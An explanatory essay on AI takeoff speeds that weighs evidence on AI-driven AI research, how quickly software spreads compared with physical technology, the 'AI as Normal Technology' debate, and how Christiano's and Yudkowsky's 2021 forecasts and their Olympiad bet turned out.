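Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu have suggested that good training data might run short. But AI might help make more, for instance by designing new practice problems for reinforcement learning. Better AI can also ease the shortage of chips by earning more revenue to buy them, though that feedback loop is slower and exists in every profitable industry.

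*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples people can reach most easily. The agents may make quick progress on an algorithm and then run out of easy improvements, leaving people to do the rest.

METR tested agents on a small but realistic problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Two of the main contributors estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026. Spending $10,000 on human work would produce a gain of about 4%, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain. AI agents had so far made only small contributions.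 The test is useful because it doesn't rely on an AI company's account of its own work, but easy improvements were already scarce when the agents started.

### How much research AI did in 2026

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is self-reported. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, based on internal records and rated by Anthropic's own models. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, meaning Claude at least collaborated with people, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter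 of work* gives a starting figure of 1% in March.

The index rose from 1% to 26% in six months, but it measures who does the work, while the loop depends on how much faster the work gets done. If the quarter that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only about 35% faster. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger.

Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That is well below the fourfold gain its engineers reported for themselves in the spring. Writing code faster doesn't speed up research equally if people then have to wait for reviews and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code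 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which shows how much a count of output can differ from progress.

Anthropic's figures on judgement are more relevant to the work people still have to do. In a comparison of decisions about AI research in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If AI gets better at choosing what to try, the shortage of human judgement may matter less.

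Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably finds the agents worth the money, but spending is an input to research. If research inputs grew rapidly while progress was only steady, that would be a sign of diminishing returns.

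Outside analysts have looked for an acceleration in AI progress. In spring 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a blog post from November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

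The same post describes the strongest evidence on the other side, METR's report on Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress in late 2025. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The report relies on private data, so outsiders can't check it.

METR's estimate of 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If progress had become 1.5 times as fast, AI would account for 0.4 of the additional 0.5. A loop at about 0.3 of the threshold strength could produce that much. The estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that research isn't yet twice as fast, and with a loop that can't sustain itself. It conflicts with the view that AI has barely affected the pace.

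*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Almost all the useful evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. To estimate how strong the feedback loop is, researchers would need to know how much each new model speeds up work on the next, but none of the published figures measures this directly.

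### How long the base rate applies

While the feedback loop is well below the threshold, people, money and machines still drive most AI progress, as they do in other technologies. Past technologies had feedback loops too, so a weak loop in AI is no reason to discard their history. A weak loop would change the yearly base rate somewhat. For example, if jumps come at a fixed rate per unit of progress, making progress 1.5 times as fast raises the chance of a large robust discontinuity on one measure from 0.1% a year to 0.15%.

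If a self-sustaining loop made research 30 times as fast, two models released four months apart would be separated by ten years of progress at the old rate. That gap would meet AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity even if progress inside the company had been smooth. No trend in the historical count includes an acceleration caused by such a loop, so the count can't be used to estimate how likely this kind of jump would be.

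The loop therefore limits how long the base rate applies. Suppose the loop has a 10% chance each year of becoming self-sustaining. The old process then lasts for an average of about 6.5 of the next ten years, so its contribution to the chance of a jump falls from 1% to 0.65%. The loop has a 65% chance of becoming self-sustaining within the decade. If a self-sustaining loop has a 10% chance of producing a jump, it adds 6.5 percentage points, ten times the base rate's contribution. If the loop's chance of becoming self-sustaining were 1% each year, the two contributions would be about equal.

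## How fast software spreads compared with physical technology

In mid-1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the United States had only about nine atomic bombs. The jump in explosive power had been enormous, but each new bomb needed its own supply of uranium or plutonium, which took months to produce. A company that trains a much better AI can copy it in minutes. If AI's abilities jump, its effects on the world might therefore jump too, unless people and institutions are slow to use it.

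### What copying adds

AI Impacts uses its example of the audio player to answer the "deployment scaling" argument, which is about how easily software can be copied. Copying a new program changes little if the machines already run one that is almost as good. A related argument, "train vs. test", concerns the computing power needed to search for a good design, train a system, and run it. Searching seems to take far more than training, and training far more than running, so by the time someone finds a design for AGI, they should have enough machines to run a vast number of copies.

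A rough calculation shows how many copies of a language model could run on the machines that trained it. By the usual approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes two per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so the same machines can process three times as many tokens in the same period. If training took 100 days and used 15 trillion tokens, they could then process 450 billion tokens a day. At ten tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 520,000 copies running continuously. The real number would be lower, because generating text uses the machines less efficiently than training does.

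AI Impacts replied that the developer could have run a similar number of copies of the previous system. If each old copy did 90% as much useful work as a new one, replacing all 520,000 would raise the total by 11%, which is also how much more one new copy does than one old copy. AI Impacts was less confident about this reply than about its reply on simple copying, and thought it might have missed a stronger form of the argument.

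The reply fails if the previous system was nearly useless for the job. The 520,000 copies would then be a new workforce instead of a slightly improved one, and the jump in ability could affect the world within days.

Customers who rarely upgrade can also experience smooth progress as a jump, just as outsiders do when a developer withholds its models. If each version is 20% better than the last and a company skips four versions, its next upgrade makes its software about 2.5 times as good.

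### How long older technologies took

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, using about two centuries of data from 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was roughly half a century for electricity and telephones, about 15 years for personal computers and less than ten for the internet. The data end in the early 2000s, so they can't include a fifty-year delay for a technology from the 1970s. This may exaggerate the trend toward shorter delays, but newer technologies do seem to have spread faster.

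Each new network could also use the infrastructure of earlier ones. Early home internet connections ran over telephone lines, and people use generative AI on the computers and phones they already own.

But a technology can arrive in a country long before people there get much out of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use electricity as an example. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing hiring and training.

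### Trying AI and depending on it

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans in August 2024 and found that 40% of adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI infrequently. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

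The estimate implies that AI makes each assisted hour 25% more productive (the productivity gain divided by the share of hours assisted). At that rate, AI would have to assist with 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Companies could also reach 10% by using a better AI for fewer hours, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of the economic effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI adoption may even have been slower than PC adoption if one allows for hours of use and the high price of early PCs. Adjusting for hours is fair, but a forecaster shouldn't adjust for price, because AI's low price is one reason to expect software to spread quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer precedents than PCs, and that they spread in years instead of decades. It adds that a survey of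 adults excludes AI that companies build into their own systems and probably misses the heaviest individual users. Counting people's hours will become less informative as AI does more work unattended, since an agent that works overnight may need only a few minutes of a person's time.

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix began as a paid service with a small catalogue. They also say that ChatGPT apparently grew only to 200 million users over the next year, once it had run out of curious early adopters.

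That slowdown may partly reflect a change in measurement, because the early figure of 100 million was an estimate of monthly users and OpenAI later reported weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, so the number doubled about every nine and a half months for almost three years. Curiosity can't explain growth that lasted so long. But someone who asks one question a week counts as one user, the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

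People can also have access to a powerful model without using it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. Software has an advantage here, because one company could change what hundreds of millions of people used by changing a default, without any of them having to learn anything.

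Adoption is slower where mistakes have serious consequences. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. The share who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

The Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. But adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds that a firm uses the technology grow at a constant rate. A curve of that kind fitted to the same two figures reaches 50% in late 2029. Neither date is an estimate of when firms will depend on AI, because the survey counts a firm that uses it for minor tasks the same as one that has reorganised around it.

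Output can lag behind use even in firms that rely heavily on AI. At Anthropic, as the last section described, the amount of code has grown much faster than the pace of research.

### How delay changes the shape of a jump

Suppose a new AI could eventually raise the world's output by a certain amount, and that firms absorb a constant fraction of the remaining gain in each short period. After *t* years, the share of the effect that has arrived is

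1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ*, the time constant, measures how slowly firms adapt.

| Years after the step | Time constant of one year | Time constant of five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 63% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 86% |

If the new AI could eventually triple world output, output would rise by 126% in the first year with the shorter time constant and by 36% with the longer one. The same jump in capability would therefore double output within a year only if adoption were fast. With slow adoption, a sudden technical advance can lead to rapid growth spread over several years.

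Adaptation does much less to slow continuing progress. If AI's potential effect doubles every year, its actual effect eventually doubles every year too, whatever the time constant. With a time constant of one year, the actual effect then stays at 59% of the potential, about nine months behind. With a time constant of five years, it stays at 22%, a little over two years behind.

This result assumes that firms change faster when they have more to gain. If laws, training and reorganisation instead limit the economy to a fixed amount of change each year, the gap between what AI could do and what people do with it will keep widening. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

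### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the stricter kind of limits. By calling AI "normal", they mean that it will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people remain in control of it. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but deny that this would cause sudden economic change.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and better methods mostly speed up the first. Turning methods into products can be slow. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where developers couldn't risk letting them make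 millions of mistakes.

Caution also slows adoption in consequential work. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason and give the example of a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could use information that hospitals wouldn't have when they needed a prediction.

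Even where safety isn't an issue, AI may have to learn the work separately in each organisation, because much of what workers know is not written down. AI may also speed up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it, and a more intelligent program wouldn't by itself fix the institutions responsible.

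These examples show that a large technical advance can have little immediate effect. They are weaker evidence that the delay will always last decades, because most of them involve either a tool that people had to build into an existing organisation or a product that could injure someone. A system that could learn an organisation's unwritten rules from its staff, as a new employee does, would remove some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

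*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions change slowly and says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. It objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't show that the technology is ordinary. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, but people still had to do the thinking, and AI may eventually do that too. If so, AI could start slowly, as electricity did, and the history of electricity could still be a poor guide to what follows.

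The forecast also depends partly on political choices. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor base their slower forecast partly on policies they recommend. They want governments to regulate AI strictly in high-risk uses, which would slow its spread. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of his and Kapoor's essay, Narayanan also advises policymakers to promote diffusion. Governments could follow either recommendation without the other.

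Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, published a long response to the essay. He thinks much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system and a better technical design can't remove them. They declined to reply point by point because they thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other, but they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement about where they agreed. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve self-improvement.

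### Whether better AI shortens the delay

Christiano expects deployment delays to shrink as AI improves. In "Takeoff speeds" he argues that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, so there should be a period in between when deployment takes a moderate amount of time. People would then see AI's effects speed up before the most powerful systems arrived.

Growth can accelerate when firms start adapting to new technology faster. Suppose firms adapt to an advance with a time constant of five years. They absorb 18% of its effect in the first year and 45% in the first three. If better AI tools then cut the time constant to one year, they absorb another 35 percentage points in the fourth year. The fourth year's economic gain is almost double the first year's, although the original advance hasn't become more valuable.

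Yudkowsky thinks regulation and bureaucracy will hold back AI's effects, and keep economic growth ordinary, until an AI can bypass them. His example is vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day but may need years to get permission to sell, so an AI that designed them in an hour would save almost no time. Perfect translation software might arrive years before AGI, but it wouldn't give anyone the right to work in another country. Similarly, an AI that was good at building houses wouldn't make it legal to build them.

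Governments might relax their rules before then. A rule that lowers a country's growth by a fraction of a percentage point can last for decades, but one that kept growth at 3% while neighbouring countries grew at 20% would be much harder to defend. Yudkowsky could answer that governments have to see the benefit somewhere before they feel this pressure, and every country might block the same things. He points out that the whole developed world rejects open borders, which he thinks would have enormous economic value.

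Yudkowsky thus agrees with *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions will strongly resist weaker AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think this resistance gives people time to control AI's effects, while Yudkowsky thinks it hides how capable AI has become. Slow adoption is consistent with both views, so figures on how many firms use AI can't settle the dispute, which depends on whether an AI could do something drastic without waiting for firms to adopt it or governments to approve it.

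Delays in using a technology can also cause a jump. Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. If AI's potential effect doubled every year during a three-year ban, it would be eight times as large when the ban ended as when it began. How suddenly that effect arrived would depend on how ready people were to use AI, but the AI itself might have improved smoothly throughout the ban.

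### Use inside AI companies

Most of these delays are much shorter inside the companies that develop AI. Their employees can try a new model before its release, without negotiating a contract or waiting for regulatory approval. They write much of their own software, so they can reorganise it around the model, and they know what the model does badly. They still need time to run experiments and review the results, but they don't have to persuade a hospital to adopt the model or redesign a factory.

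In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the global economy, and gives this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. If he is right, AI companies could use each new model to develop the next while other firms adopted AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity. A hospital that took three years to approve a system would then be using one several generations older than those the developer used itself.

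## How predictions from each view have turned out

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts about AI that people can now check. They were arguing partly about whose record was better. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky should either stop claiming a better record or bet on what would happen next. He let Yudkowsky choose the topic and said he would make every forecast by extrapolating the trend (Christiano and colleagues).

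They agreed on very few bets. Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before AI becomes extremely powerful, and that he would extrapolate most trends too. He expected some of them to break upwards but couldn't say which, so he would have had to bet on a whole portfolio. Both men also made looser forecasts, mostly in Yudkowsky and Christiano:

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
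| Coding assistants | Improve in small steps | Some jumps, and imitators; neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him |
| Revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding system | Starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | No figure |
| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars before AI transforms the world | His model nearly rules this out |
| Nvidia | Loses its large markup | No forecast |
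| World output | Very likely grows 10% in some year before any catastrophe | Little effect from AI until the end |

### Coding assistants and their revenue

Coding assistants improved step by step, as Christiano expected, from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. This also fits Yudkowsky's forecast, since several companies imitated OpenAI and some new models were noticeably better than the ones before. Coding assistants didn't stagnate, but Yudkowsky had said only that stagnation wouldn't surprise him.

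Christiano's revenue forecast was almost certainly too low. An assistant that earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled its revenue every year would earn $160 million in 2026. The available figures for AI companies are unaudited, cover all their products, and scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, gives $6 billion for OpenAI in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios (2026), citing unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported a further rise by September 2026. Reuters, relying on a single source, reported in August that Anthropic had passed $65 billion. Even if only 1% of Anthropic's revenue came from coding, that would be $650 million a year, about four times Christiano's figure.

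It is hard to say which view this favours, because neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky stated a range for revenue growth. A broad forecast like Yudkowsky's can't be badly wrong, but a narrower one deserves more credit if it comes true. Suppose Christiano had given a 60% chance to yearly growth between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, and Yudkowsky 30%. Growth in that range would have doubled the odds in favour of Christiano's view. OpenAI's revenue instead more than tripled in a year, which might have been outside the range Christiano expected but inside Yudkowsky's.

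Revenue is also an indirect measure of ability. Christiano pointed out that programmers would take time to adopt even a much better assistant, so its sales would grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky added that competition could hold down a company's earnings while its product became far more valuable.

### Investment and Nvidia

Christiano predicted investment better than Yudkowsky did. The largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026 was below the trillions he had in mind, but far above his estimates of AI spending in 2021. Yudkowsky had expected investment to rise quickly only if AI could earn huge profits in ways that regulators couldn't block. Software for programmers may meet that condition, since he described it as relatively unregulated. The amount invested also can't settle his main objection, that the decisive system may come from a small project outside the crowded part of the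 field.

Nvidia is the clearest miss for Christiano so far. He expected customers eventually to move away from its chips, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies that benefit from AI. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and the semiconductor companies he had bought instead rose 50%. Nvidia was still growing very fast in the summer of 2026, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026). Revenue doesn't reveal the markup, but customers plainly hadn't left. Yudkowsky gets no credit for this, because he made no forecast of his own. But Nvidia's growth does count against the idea that rivals soon compete away a valuable lead, which Christiano also applies to AI developers.

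### Forecasts with numbers

In November 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano about self-driving cars in 2024 (Christiano and Yudkowsky). Christiano gave a one in three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving by then. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would be operating in about half of the big American cities. Neither happened, which his figures had given a 60% chance. Yudkowsky gave no figures, so the result doesn't show whose view predicted better.

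Yudkowsky and Christiano both estimated how long software takes to bring as much progress as a doubling of hardware. Yudkowsky suggested about three months, and expected software to matter even more as AI approached human level. Christiano guessed about a year. Better software would therefore cut the computation needed for a task 16-fold a year by Yudkowsky's estimate and twofold by Christiano's.

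Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a range for language models that includes Christiano's figure and excludes Yudkowsky's, but some estimates that count every kind of improvement are much higher. Christiano also predicted that the computation needed for most tasks would take more than a year to halve, which now looks too cautious.

Broad measures of AI ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons, broke upwards from their older trends, so extending those trends would have predicted too little progress. The portfolio that Yudkowsky wanted might well have paid out. But the change was mainly in the pace of progress, with at most a modest jump, and Christiano also expects progress to accelerate as takeoff approaches. The break is therefore stronger evidence against simple extrapolation than against gradual progress.

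### The Olympiad bet

The only formal bet with odds from both Christiano and Yudkowsky was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. The bet came out of an exchange in November 2021, and Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

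Christiano gave an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which is usually the sixth. He gave a bronze or silver medal perhaps a 20% chance, which he thought was much more likely than gold, and said that neither would change his mind.

They were betting for credit as forecasters instead of money. A standard way to keep score compares the probabilities that two people gave to what happened, and takes the logarithm to base 2 so that results add up:

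- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits.

One bit of evidence would lead someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano suggested that readers update by this amount, then withdrew the suggestion because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question. One commenter would have shifted the weights by only about 5%.

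In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal standard. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* notes that people first had to translate the problems for them. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model read the official problems, worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that both systems scored 35, solving the first five problems but not the sixth.

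Manifold's online prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Some traders were unsure whether an AI built after the contest but before the end of 2025 would count. Christiano explained on the Manifold page that he had meant one built before the contest. According to a comment on his original post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed the result.

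Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. The result doesn't refute Christiano's forecast, since about one in twelve events with a probability of 8% should happen. It matters more because Christiano had said he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3.

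Yet he also said that the bet was poor evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. His view of takeoff changed for a different reason, which was that a gold medal would suggest the pace of takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social circumstances than on gradual increases in model size.

The way AI reached gold partly weakens that reason. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company hadn't used a narrow method made for the task. The best AI score also rose by seven points in a year, which is the value of a single problem. That looks like fast, fairly steady progress by general-purpose systems. The bet is better evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress than that he was wrong to expect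 it to be smooth.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to outdoing the best people at it, as it had taken less time in Go than in chess. AI reached gold in the contest about three and a half years after Christiano's post. That fits both Yudkowsky's forecast and Christiano's prediction that such changes would take years instead of decades.

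### Whether takeoff has faced a test

World output was still growing at roughly 3% a year in 2026, so it hadn't doubled in four years or grown by 10% in one. Yudkowsky had said that 10% growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted. The lack of such growth slightly favours Yudkowsky, but Christiano hadn't expected it so soon. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, he gave only a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045.

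By Christiano's definition, takeoff hasn't begun. His central claim is about which comes first, a four-year doubling of output or a one-year doubling, and neither has happened. Yudkowsky's central claim is about what AI does after it crosses some threshold, and he doesn't think it has crossed one. This suggests that events since 2021 have tested neither claim. Yudkowsky's view is also awkward to bet on, because he expects to be proved right only when everyone dies. Christiano offered to concede earlier, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before.

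Christiano's claim about doublings can become less likely before either doubling happens. After two years of 3% growth, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double over the four. Anyone who expects AI to double the world economy within one year, starting before the end of 2028, is therefore close to predicting a fast takeoff by his test, however smoothly AI improves. AI progress since 2021 has been rapid and mostly smooth, which supports his view of the technology but leaves less time for his economic forecast to come true.

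Christiano rejects the argument that nothing has been tested, because he counts ordinary results as evidence too. His example was EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games. The improvement turned out to be much smaller than Yudkowsky had first supposed. DeepMind published similar work almost immediately, so outsiders hadn't pulled far ahead of it, and it apparently hadn't cared much about learning from so little play. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that he should gain some credit whenever events look boring, because he had given boring outcomes a higher probability than Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky broadly agreed.

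This credit can add up. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would lose perhaps 10–20% each time. If Yudkowsky's view gave each ordinary result 10% less probability than Christiano's did, ten independent results would favour Christiano by about 2.9 to 1. At 20% less, the ratio would be about 9 to 1, which would easily outweigh the Olympiad bet. But results in AI are rarely independent, because the same few companies use similar methods.

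Yudkowsky also argues that ordinary results are weak evidence about takeoff. He imagines a prehistoric investor who wants faster animals. The investor would back cheetahs and ignore humans, because human intelligence did nothing for speed until people could build vehicles, and by then they already dominated the planet. Profitable AI products might likewise improve smoothly for years while a different kind of AI, not yet good enough to sell, approached the threshold for takeoff.

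Christiano answers that AI should be compared with the breeder, so the important question is when AI starts to replace the people who design better machines, not when it becomes a better machine itself. He expects mediocre AI to be extremely valuable for research years before any AI can take over the world. Yudkowsky says that if AI were replacing people at designing better robots, it would sound to him as though the world were about to end or already had.

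On this point, behaviour before takeoff helps to separate the two views. Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic, still supervised by humans, is close to the gradual automation that Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that doing supervised work is not the same as replacing researchers. In 2021 Christiano imagined AI making the whole field twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If research becomes twice as fast, the time until the next doubling will be much better evidence than anything either of them has been able to bet on so far.
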